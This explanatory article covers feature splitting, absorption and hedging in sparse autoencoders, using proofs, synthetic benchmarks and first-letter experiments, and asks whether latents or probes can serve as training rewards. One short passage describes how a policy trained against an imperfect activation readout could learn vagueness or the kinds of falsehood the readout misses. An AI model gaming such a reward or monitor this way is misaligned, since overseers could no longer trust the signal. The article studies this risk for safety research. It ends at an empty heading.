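# Feature absorption and splitting in sparse autoencoders, and whether latents make safe rewards

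## Sparse autoencoders, probes and rewards read from activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations, or internal numbers, of a larger network (usually a language model) to break them into parts that people can understand. Each part, called a latent, is active on only some pieces of text. Many latents look like detectors for a recognisable concept, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or a deceptive statement, but the match is often loose. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent. In feature absorption, a broad latent fails to activate on some instances of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead. Both effects matter when people use latents to interpret a model, and they matter more when a latent supplies the reward in training, because its errors then affect what the model learns.

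### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, called an activation.

Most numbers in the vector do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit of a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation for the token "short" would then be roughly a sum of vectors: one for the word itself, one for its beginning with S, and others for its grammar and context.

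A model seems to need far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, but a space can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions. The further hypothesis of superposition is that models use directions that overlap slightly. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping concept present, which is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once. Both hypotheses have exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reviews evidence that days of the week and months lie on circles in two-dimensional planes, which no single direction captures, though this interpretation remains contested.

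### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. An SAE does this with two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values, one for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector, $b_i$ is a learned number, and ReLU replaces anything below zero with zero. The latent "fires" when the result is positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whichever latents fired:

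$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $c$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly each latent fires, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every decoder direction to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents for each token.

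An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that fire on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, all with an L0 below 300. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the widest SAE, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

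The loss contains no concept labels. It measures only how accurately and sparsely the latents reconstruct activations, so any match between a latent and a human concept is a by-product. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and a separate map, the decoder, determines what the latent contributes when it does. Training does not force the two to correspond to the same concept, and absorption depends on this freedom.

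### How a latent gets its name

A new latent has only an index number. To name it, a person reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and looks for what they share. Templeton and colleagues drew their displayed examples from the top 20 texts for each latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the automated version, in which one language model writes a description from the examples and another tries to predict from that description where the latent fires on new text.

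An example with invented counts shows what such a procedure can establish. Suppose someone has labelled 1,000 claims in a model's answers, 100 of which are false, and a latent named "false claim" behaves as follows.

| | Claim is false | Claim is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Latent is silent | 37 | 893 | 930 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that are correct, here 63 out of 70, or 0.90. Recall is the share of false claims on which the latent fires, here 63 out of 100, or 0.63. The 7 true claims on which it fires are false alarms, and the 37 false claims it doesn't fire on are misses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. It is 0.74 here, and it stays low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy would be 95.6%, which would hide the low recall, because most claims are true and the latent correctly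 doesn't fire on them.

A person who names the latent from its firings looks at the top row of the table. The 37 misses are in the second row, among 930 cases where the latent did not fire and which nobody has reason to read. Automated scoring on a random sample of new texts will also seldom find a miss if the concept is rare, because few of the texts will contain it.

Early work on SAEs deliberately put more effort into precision than recall. Bricken and colleagues, who called these "specificity" and "sensitivity", wanted to show that latents avoid the mix of unrelated topics found in single neurons. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Among random examples, they also found five cases of the Arabic prefix "al-" on which the latent did not fire,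 and a different latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

Recall is harder to measure for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about 1,000 firings of each of four latents against the latent's proposed description, and strong firings scored well. They reported more difficulty with recall, because it is hard to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. Instead, they offered a spot check, in which the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Even precision is secure only for the strongest firings. The same latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of its firings have nothing to do with the bridge and that naming a latent from its strongest examples therefore gives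 a false sense of security.

Tian and colleagues tested recall at scale. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how often the latent fired on those. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Most latents therefore did well, but a high description score did not guarantee high recall. The test can also overestimate recall, because the new texts imitate examples on which the latent already fires and may leave out parts of the concept on which it never does.

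### Supervised probes

The older way to read a concept from activations begins with the concept. Someone collects examples, labels each one as containing the concept or not, and fits a small classifier to the activations. The usual choice is a linear probe trained by logistic regression, which computes

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and treats the result as the probability that the concept is present. Inside this formula is the same expression, $w \cdot x + b$, as in the SAE's encoder. A single latent and a linear probe thus do nearly the same arithmetic, and what separates them is where $w$ comes from. For the probe, training chooses $w$ to agree with labels. For the latent, training chooses $w$ to help rebuild activations sparsely, and a person supplies the label afterwards.

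The probe's advantage is that training penalizes both misses and false alarms on the labelled examples. But it can learn to detect something that only correlates with the label in those examples. If every false claim in the training set mentions a date, a probe that responds to dates will seem to detect false claims well. Shi and colleagues note that a probe with access to all coordinates of the activation can combine many such correlates, and that a successful probe shows only that a property is readable, not that the model uses it. A linear probe can read broad families of properties even from networks with random, untrained weights.

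A k-sparse probe falls between the two. It is a probe that may use only k chosen latents (or neurons). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first fits a probe to all latents with a penalty that drives most weights towards zero, then keeps the k latents with the largest weights and fits a new probe to only those. The labels determine which latents the probe uses and how it weights them, but the SAE still determines when each latent fires. With k = 1, the method is a search for the best single latent.

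### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same small model and saw latents divide into families as the SAEs grew wider. One latent for base64, an encoding that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits, became three in a larger SAE, each with a narrower role.

Chanin and colleagues studied a concept that is easy to label, the first letter of a word, in Google's Gemma 2 2B model. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for "starts with L", one firing on lower-case letters and the other on upper-case. K-sparse probing shows this split, because increasing k from 1 to 2 raises the probe's F1 sharply for L but barely changes it for N.

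This kind of split does little harm. Both latents are easy to recognise, together they cover the concept, and anyone who wants a detector for L in general can add them up. The finer division may be more useful for some purposes. Other splits are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues cite work on the older model GPT-2 small in which a binary property, the position of a name in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no evident theme.

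Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a problematic variant of splitting. It arises between a parent feature and a child feature that is present only when the parent is. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so its activation contains one direction for the word and another for the letter. The natural way to reconstruct the activation is to fire one latent for each direction. But the SAE can instead add the letter's direction to the decoder direction of the "short" latent and leave the "starts with S" latent off. The reconstruction is equally good, and the sparsity penalty falls because one latent fires instead of two. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short".

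Ordinary inspection does not reveal the gap. The strongest examples of the "starts with S" latent all start with S. The strongest examples of the other latent are all forms of the word "short", so it is labeled "short", even though it also supplies the information about the first letter. The reconstruction error is no worse. Finding the gap requires running the "starts with S" latent over a list of words known to start with S. Adding the second latent fixes splitting, but fixing absorption this way requires finding every word-specific or phrase-specific latent that has absorbed part of the concept. A dictionary supplies the list needed for first letters, but no such list exists for deception or factual error, the concepts that people most want to detect.

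Splitting and absorption are not sharply distinct. The Arabic latent that did not fire on "al-" could be an example of either. It is probably closer to harmless splitting, because the latent that fired instead was also specific to Arabic script.

### Rewards read from activations

In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) produces outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, but much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way. To find invented facts in a long answer on medieval law, for example, a person or another model with a search engine has to look up each claim.

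A reward readout is a number computed from activations and used as a reward or penalty in place of that check. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue that models often represent a concept internally even when they cannot state it reliably in words, so a model's activations may indicate which of its claims are doubtful. In their work on invented facts, the readout was about 90 times cheaper per rewarded response than the grader with web search that it was trained to imitate. A readout can also be dense, with a score for each claim in an answer, whereas a final check would give one score for the whole answer. They add that a small readout on fixed activations has fewer ways to fit limited data wrongly than a reward model that is itself a full language model. Despite the word "features" in the title, their readouts are supervised probes. Other experiments have used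 dictionary latents.

When answers are hard to check, correct labels are scarce, and a probe inherits the labellers' mistakes. A latent is attractive as a reward in this setting because an SAE trains without labels, and a person only has to find a suitable latent. But the lack of correct labels also makes it hard to find the cases where that latent fails to activate when it should.

A latent or a supervised probe may track a correlate of a concept instead of the concept itself. Suppose invented claims tend to contain precise names and dates, and a readout meant to detect falsehood detects that precision instead. It would make a roughly steady number of mistakes as a monitor, but using it as a training penalty would push the policy towards vagueness, because it would penalise precise truths and miss vague falsehoods. If a latent doesn't fire on some kinds of falsehood, the policy could also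 avoid the penalty by coming to favour those kinds. A readout's score on a fixed set of examples is therefore not enough to show whether it is safe to train against. Judging whether a latent or a supervised probe errs less dangerously also requires knowing where each one errs and how easily training can lead a policy into those errors.

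## Why training for sparsity produces silent cases: proofs and synthetic data

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without harming reconstruction. A short calculation gives the size of the reduction, and researchers have confirmed the effect on synthetic activations. They build these activations from directions they choose, so they know exactly when each latent should fire.

### Why a gap lowers the loss

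In this example, a parent feature ("starts with S") has direction $u_1$ and a child feature ("short") has direction $u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent, so there are three possible activations: $u_1$ when the parent occurs alone (20% of tokens), $u_1 + u_2$ when both occur (5%), and zero when neither occurs (75%). The SAE has two latents, whose decoder directions are also unit vectors.

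In a faithful code, latent 1 has the decoder direction $u_1$ and latent 2 has the direction $u_2$. In an absorbing code, latent 1 still has $u_1$, but latent 2 points halfway between the two features, along $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The vector $u_1 + u_2$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so latent 2 alone can reconstruct it by firing at $\sqrt{2}$.

| Activation | Probability | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
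|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.20 | latent 1 fires at 1 | latent 1 fires at 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | latents 1 and 2 each fire at 1 | latent 2 fires at 1.41 |
| Neither | 0.75 | none | none |
| Average sum of latent values (L1) | | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The standard sparsity penalty is the L1 figure multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The L1 figure is $0.20 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.30$ for the faithful code and $0.20 + \sqrt{2} \times 0.05 \approx 0.271$ for the absorbing one. Both codes reconstruct every activation perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty, and the absorbing code has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$.

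No perfect reconstruction has a lower L1 penalty than the absorbing code. By the triangle inequality, when decoder directions have length 1, the values of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. The two non-zero activations have lengths 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, and the absorbing code meets both minimums. Adding more latents to the SAE would not lower these minimums.

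The gap is in the encoder. In the absorbing code, latent 1 has encoder direction $u_1 - u_2$, so its activation is 1 on the parent alone and $1 - 1 = 0$ on the parent and child together.

Training moves in small steps, so it also matters whether a path leads downhill from one code to the other. Chanin and colleagues prove that one does. They describe a family of codes with a parameter $\delta$ running from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbing), in which latent 1 reads along $u_1 - \delta u_2$ and latent 2 writes along $u_2 + \delta u_1$. When both features are present, latent 1 fires at $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 fires at 1. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, while the average penalty is

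$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2 - \delta)$$

which falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25. It ends at 0.25 instead of 0.271 because their penalty ignores the length of latent 2's decoder direction, which grows to $\sqrt{2}$ along the way. Counting that length makes the saving smaller, but the penalty still falls at every step.

As a detector of the parent feature, latent 1 in the absorbing code has a precision of 1 and a recall of $0.20/0.25 = 0.80$. Recall can fall further when the parent has more children. If it had four that never occurred together, each on 5% of tokens, and occurred alone on another 5%, full absorption would reduce recall to 0.20 and leave precision at 1. Absorbing a child reduces L1 by about 0.59 times the child's frequency, so the pressure to absorb is greatest for common children. Latent 1 therefore misses whole sub-kinds of the concept, the ones that have their own latents.

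### The four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds the absorbing code by building activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each, always with strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these activations, with a penalty weight of 0.00003.

When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly, with one latent for each. In the next experiment, feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, and its overall frequency stayed at 5%. These are the probabilities in the calculation above, and the trained SAE had the predicted form. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 had a decoder direction that mixed both features. The SAE still represented features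 2 and 3 perfectly. The two experiments differed only in whether feature 1 implied feature 0, so this hierarchy caused the change in the latents.

Absorption leaves an asymmetry between encoder and decoder. The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly the parent's direction, but its encoder direction has a negative component of the child. In the idealised code, the cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about 0.71. Inspecting only the decoder would show a clean "starts with S" direction, but a reward based on the latent's value would depend on the encoder, where the gap is. In this toy setting, measuring the activation along the decoder direction would avoid the gap, because $u_1 \cdot (u_1 + u_2) = 1$. In a language model, the same measurement would also pick up part of every overlapping direction.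 Chanin and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry could help detect absorption, but caution that it may have other causes.

They also relaxed the conditions, because real features vary in strength and seldom imply each other perfectly. When they let the parent feature's strength vary, the parent latent could fire weakly when the child was present instead of going silent, which they call partial absorption. It fired at 1.00 on the parent alone and at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and it went silent when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The child latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent fires a little to correct the ratio. A test that checks only whether the latent fires would count 0.22 as a success, but a reward proportional to the latent's value would be less than a quarter of its proper size.

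Absorption was weaker in another run, where 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. The parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. The loss gives a reason to expect some absorption here too. If the child latent carries a small fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the sparsity penalty falls by an amount proportional to $\delta$, while the squared error when the child occurs alone is proportional to $\delta^2$. For small enough $\delta$, the reduction in the penalty is always larger than the error.

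Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active latents does not prevent absorption. TopK SAEs apply the limit to each token, and BatchTopK SAEs apply it on average over a batch. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents on 12 features, one of which implied another, and found clear absorption. This is probably because an average of 2.14 features were present at once, so a faithful code exceeded the limit of two. An absorbing code needs one latent fewer whenever parent and child occur together, which lowers the average to 1.90. A fixed limit therefore creates the same pressure to absorb as a penalty, at least when it is too low for a faithful code.

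### A formula for a different kind of absorption

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but it gives no threshold at which absorption begins. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives such a threshold, but it uses "absorption" to mean a different event, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction.

The model is a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by the family, $r_i$ is perpendicular to $v$ and specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how distinct the children are. When $k$ children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions. The loss for a code is its squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent.

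Giving each child its own latent uses $k$ latents and makes no error, so it costs $\lambda k$. Using one latent for the whole family costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, because the code loses what distinguishes the children. The shared latent becomes the cheaper choice when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three children present, the threshold for $\lambda$ is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 1.5 with separate latents and 1.25 with the shared latent, so the family collapses. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the losses are 0.9 and 1.05, so the children keep their own latents. With only one child present there is no threshold, because sharing does not reduce the sparsity penalty.

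For a detector, this collapse is almost the reverse of the silence on "short". A collapsed "fruit" latent fires on every fruit, and the SAE loses the difference between apples and pears. On the other side of the threshold, each child latent carries the common direction $v$ and no general latent fires, which is closer to what Chanin and colleagues describe. An SAE that avoids collapse by this formula can therefore still have a "false claim" latent that stays silent on many false claims. Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction and state that their theorem does not predict when latents skip part of a concept.

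They compared the formula with synthetic data for 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$, and its predictions of the switch were off by at most 5.3%. This is weaker support than it seems, because they computed the two costs directly on sampled activations without training any SAEs. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether the most common number of active children can stand in for the whole distribution. When they trained TopK SAEs, the prediction held in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children.

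The researchers' preregistered test failed on a real language model, Pythia-160m. The correlation was +0.41, but they had required −0.6 or lower, and they traced the result to family size. A measure they developed afterwards had the predicted sign on held-out word families, with correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 at two layers. This supports some effect of hierarchy on decoder directions, but provides little evidence about whether a latent fires when it should.

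### How correlates enter a latent

Absorption explains misses but not false alarms, since latent 1 in the calculation never fires without its feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identifies a source of false alarms. When an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, it mixes correlated features in the latents it has, which the paper calls feature hedging.

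The earlier numbers can illustrate this. Keep the parent alone at 20% and both features at 5%, but allow only one latent, which reads and writes along a single direction of length 1. If that direction is $u_1$, the latent rebuilds the parent perfectly and misses $u_2$ whenever the child is present, for an average squared error of 0.05. If the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ towards $u_2$, the error becomes

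$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The turn makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the common activation and better on the rare one. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the turn is about 13 degrees and the child's share of the direction is about 0.24 times the parent's. *Feature Hedging* reports a ratio of about a quarter, in both encoder and decoder, for an SAE trained with the same probabilities.

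A heavier sparsity penalty did not remove this mixture. Because the child occurs only with the parent, the mixed latent does not fire on any extra activations that the penalty could suppress. For the same reason, a strict hierarchy produces no false alarms, but the latent fires too strongly when the child is present.

False alarms are possible when the second feature can occur without the first. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a second feature that was present in 20% of activations containing the first feature and 10% of those without it. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the latent again mixed the two. With a weight of 0.1, it learned only the first feature, because the penalty for the extra firings now outweighed the benefit of mixing. An SAE with enough latents for both features learned them correctly.

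They then reversed the correlation, making the second feature less likely when the first was present. The latent acquired a negative component of the second feature. A heavier sparsity penalty did not remove this component, because it does not make the latent fire more often. Such a latent responds less strongly when the two features occur together, which is rare, so a reward based on it would understate unusual cases of its concept.

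A "false claim" latent could learn to respond to precise dates in this way if the SAE has no latent for dates. The theory requires only that false claims and precise dates be correlated, and most concepts in ordinary text correlate with some other concept.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Features affected | a child that implies its parent | any correlated pair |
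| Latents available | one for each feature | one for only one of the features |
| Encoder and decoder | differ from each other | shift together |
| Effect of a wider SAE | worse | better |
| Error as a detector | misses | false alarms, if the correlate can occur alone |

Changing an SAE's width to reduce either absorption or hedging makes the other worse. A narrower SAE has fewer of the specific latents that absorb general features, but it also leaves more features without a latent, which increases hedging. To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, then subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the remaining movement was much higher for narrow SAEs, but it was above zero for every SAE tested, including the widest, which had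 65,536 latents.

Under the definition in *Feature Hedging*, a hedged latent keeps its encoder and decoder aligned, and a mismatch between them points to absorption. *HiPACE* instead treats hedging as a mismatch and cites a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between encoder and decoder as evidence against it. Under the *Feature Hedging* definition, that similarity does not rule out hedging.

### Too few active latents

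An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features, each present in 40% of activations, for an average of two per activation. The first feature correlates positively with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five perfectly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each also took on a component of the first, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. With negative correlations, that component was negative.

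In a larger experiment, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and 11 present on average, the loss strongly favoured the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions had an error of 4.88. With 11 features present and five latents active, a correct latent reconstructs only its own feature, while a mixed latent reconstructs most of its own feature and part of the features that usually occur with it. The mixture is wrong when those other features are absent, but it lowers the average error.

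Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also state a theorem that when L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so a small step towards a mixture always reduces the error. Better initialisation or longer training therefore can't solve the problem. Raising L0 to the correct value late in training helped only partly. SAEs that began with an L0 of 2 and ended at the correct 11 kept many wrong latents, whereas those that began at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct features.

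Too high an L0 also causes mixing, because the SAE has more active latents than it needs and many poor solutions reconstruct well. But many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, which was too high, while every latent was affected at 5, which was too low. When L0 is too low, the mixed dictionary reconstructs better than the correct one, so the common practice of plotting reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the SAE with the lower curve favors the wrong dictionary.

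The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the similarity between decoder directions, which rises when latents mix in the same features. For layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this estimate and the accuracy of k-sparse probes both pointed to an L0 of around 200, but many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. They warn that the estimate is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one.

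A latent that mixes in a correlated feature does not always produce false alarms. The toy experiments measured the directions of latents and did not count wrong firings. When the correlate appears alone, it raises the mixed latent's value, but the latent fires only if that value passes its threshold, and a sparse SAE lets few latents fire. Low-L0 SAEs tend to have high precision and low recall. In those SAEs, the mixing may mostly misrank the cases on which the latent fires, because some true instances score too high when the correlate is also present. A reward that uses the latent's value would misrank those cases too.

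### Thousands of known features

Experiments with a few dozen features don't show whether the errors persist at a more realistic size. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions must therefore overlap, and a direction's largest cosine similarity with any other averages about 0.15. About 34 features are present at once, and the most common occur far more often than the rarest.

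Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root with four children, 16 features below those and 64 at the bottom. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal". Weak correlations connect features beyond the trees. The data thus contain the conditions for both absorption and hedging, and the recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number needed to represent every feature.

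Because every feature is known, the precision and recall table can be computed exactly for every latent. The benchmark matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, then checks every firing against the feature's true activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations using only the first part of their list of latents, had the best F1 scores and matched the true directions most closely, but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed well by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the true features.

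*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same synthetic data and ranked the types differently. It measured the average best cosine similarity between true and learned directions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| SAE type | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
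| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The Matryoshka SAE ranks last here but first in *SynthSAEBench*. The two papers used different measures and training settings, so neither ranking shows which type is best. The similarity measure also ignores whether a latent fires at the right times, which matters most for a reward. Both sets of results show that good reconstruction does not imply correct latents. With 100 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE explained 84% of the variance in the activations but had a similarity of only 0.375. Every type did better with 100 active latents than with 20, as expected if an L0 below the true value of 34 does more harm than one above it.

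Comparing SAE latents with supervised probes requires care even on synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that their benchmark reproduces the poor performance of SAE latents in probing tasks on language models, where logistic-regression probes do better. A latent's F1 falls short of 1 partly because the SAE learned the wrong direction or developed a gap, and partly because 16,384 directions overlap in 768 dimensions, which lets an unrelated feature push the latent over its threshold. The overlap can do the same to any linear readout, including a probe trained on perfect labels, so only the first part of the shortfall counts against SAEs in particular.

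*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 SAEs trained on this data with a "perfect oracle", an upper reference point whose decoder contains the first 4,096 true directions and whose latent values are the true ones. The oracle is useful for checking whether a benchmark gives a correct dictionary a high score. It does not show that training could produce such a dictionary, because its latent values are taken from the known answers rather than computed by an encoder from overlapping activations.

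Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe *SynthSAEBench* as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear directions by construction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. The proofs and toy experiments show persuasively that the training objective is enough to produce silent cases and mixed latents, even without noisy data, non-linear features or a failure of optimisation. Better optimisation of the same loss would make absorption more complete.

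The argument is weaker as a forecast of how often a particular latent errs. A benchmark's designers choose how many features belong to trees (about two thirds in this one), how common each child is and how strongly features correlate. A concept with few child features, or whose children have no latents, could have far fewer gaps than these data suggest. "Starts with S" has a child for every S-word, and each child always implies the parent. "This claim is false" might have children such as "invented citation" or "wrong date", but we would need to measure whether a language model represents them as separate directions and whether an SAE gives them latents.

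## Measured misses in language-model dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues could get an exact count of misses because a program can label every word-like token in the model's vocabulary by its first letter. Gemma 2 2B also names first letters well for both short and long tokens, although it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer.

### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues used tokens made up entirely of English letters, with or without a leading space. They put each token into a prompt that gives solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. They recorded the activation at the tested token, here "dog", and trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens. They tested the probes and the latents on the remaining 20%.

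The latents came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues used the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which cover every layer of the 2B model at a range of L0 values. For each SAE and each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple. Choosing the latent by k-sparse probing with k = 1 gave nearly identical results, so a poor choice of latent is unlikely to explain low scores.

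No SAE matched the probes, and none eliminated both misses and false alarms. First-letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0, so raising L0 reduced misses but increased false alarms. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half.

Chanin and colleagues warn against reading these peaks as the best L0, because the peak differs between letters. For rare letters such as Z, it was at the lowest L0 available, while for others it was at around 30 to 50. The peaks are also well below the L0 of around 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for the same model, partly from k-sparse probes. The two findings may be compatible, because a probe that combines several latents can use some of them to correct the false alarms of others, which isn't possible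 with a single latent.

### The silence on "short"

In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 is the "starts with S" latent, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", where latent 1085, the latent for that word, fires instead.

The probe for S correctly classifies "short", and the model can spell it, so the information about the first letter must still be present in the activation. To find where it went, Chanin and colleagues compared the latents' decoder directions with the direction of the probe. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its value times this similarity (for decoder directions of length 1), so the two differences cancel:

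| | Relative value when firing | Similarity to the probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 6510 on a typical S-word | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Latent 1085 on "short" | about 5 | 0.12 | about 0.6 |

The model therefore receives about as much of the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 as it would from the general latent. Yet someone searching for S-latents by directional similarity alone would find latent 6510 at once and have little reason to pick latent 1085.

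A matching direction does not prove that the model uses it, so the next step was an ablation, in which the experimenter sets a latent's value to zero, reruns the model and measures the change in its answer. The measure was

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's raw score (its logit) for the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong letters. To keep the SAE itself from disturbing the model, Chanin and colleagues added its reconstruction error back, so that the output changed only when they changed a latent. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" had an effect of more than 6 on $m$, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. A fall of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter.

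A further ablation traced this result to the latent's first-letter component rather than to the word's identity, which latent 1085 also carries and without which the model could hardly name the first letter. Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and then ablated what remained. This deleted everything the latent contributes about "short" except the first letter, and it no longer had a significant effect on the answer. The decoder direction has a similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, so the component responsible makes up only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length.

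Another experiment in the same study tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual value. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this often replaced the answer, but the averages hid large differences between tokens. The answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce such failures, because setting a latent to zero does nothing on a token where it is already inactive, but the researchers did not check this explanation token by token.

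### How the study counts splitting and absorption

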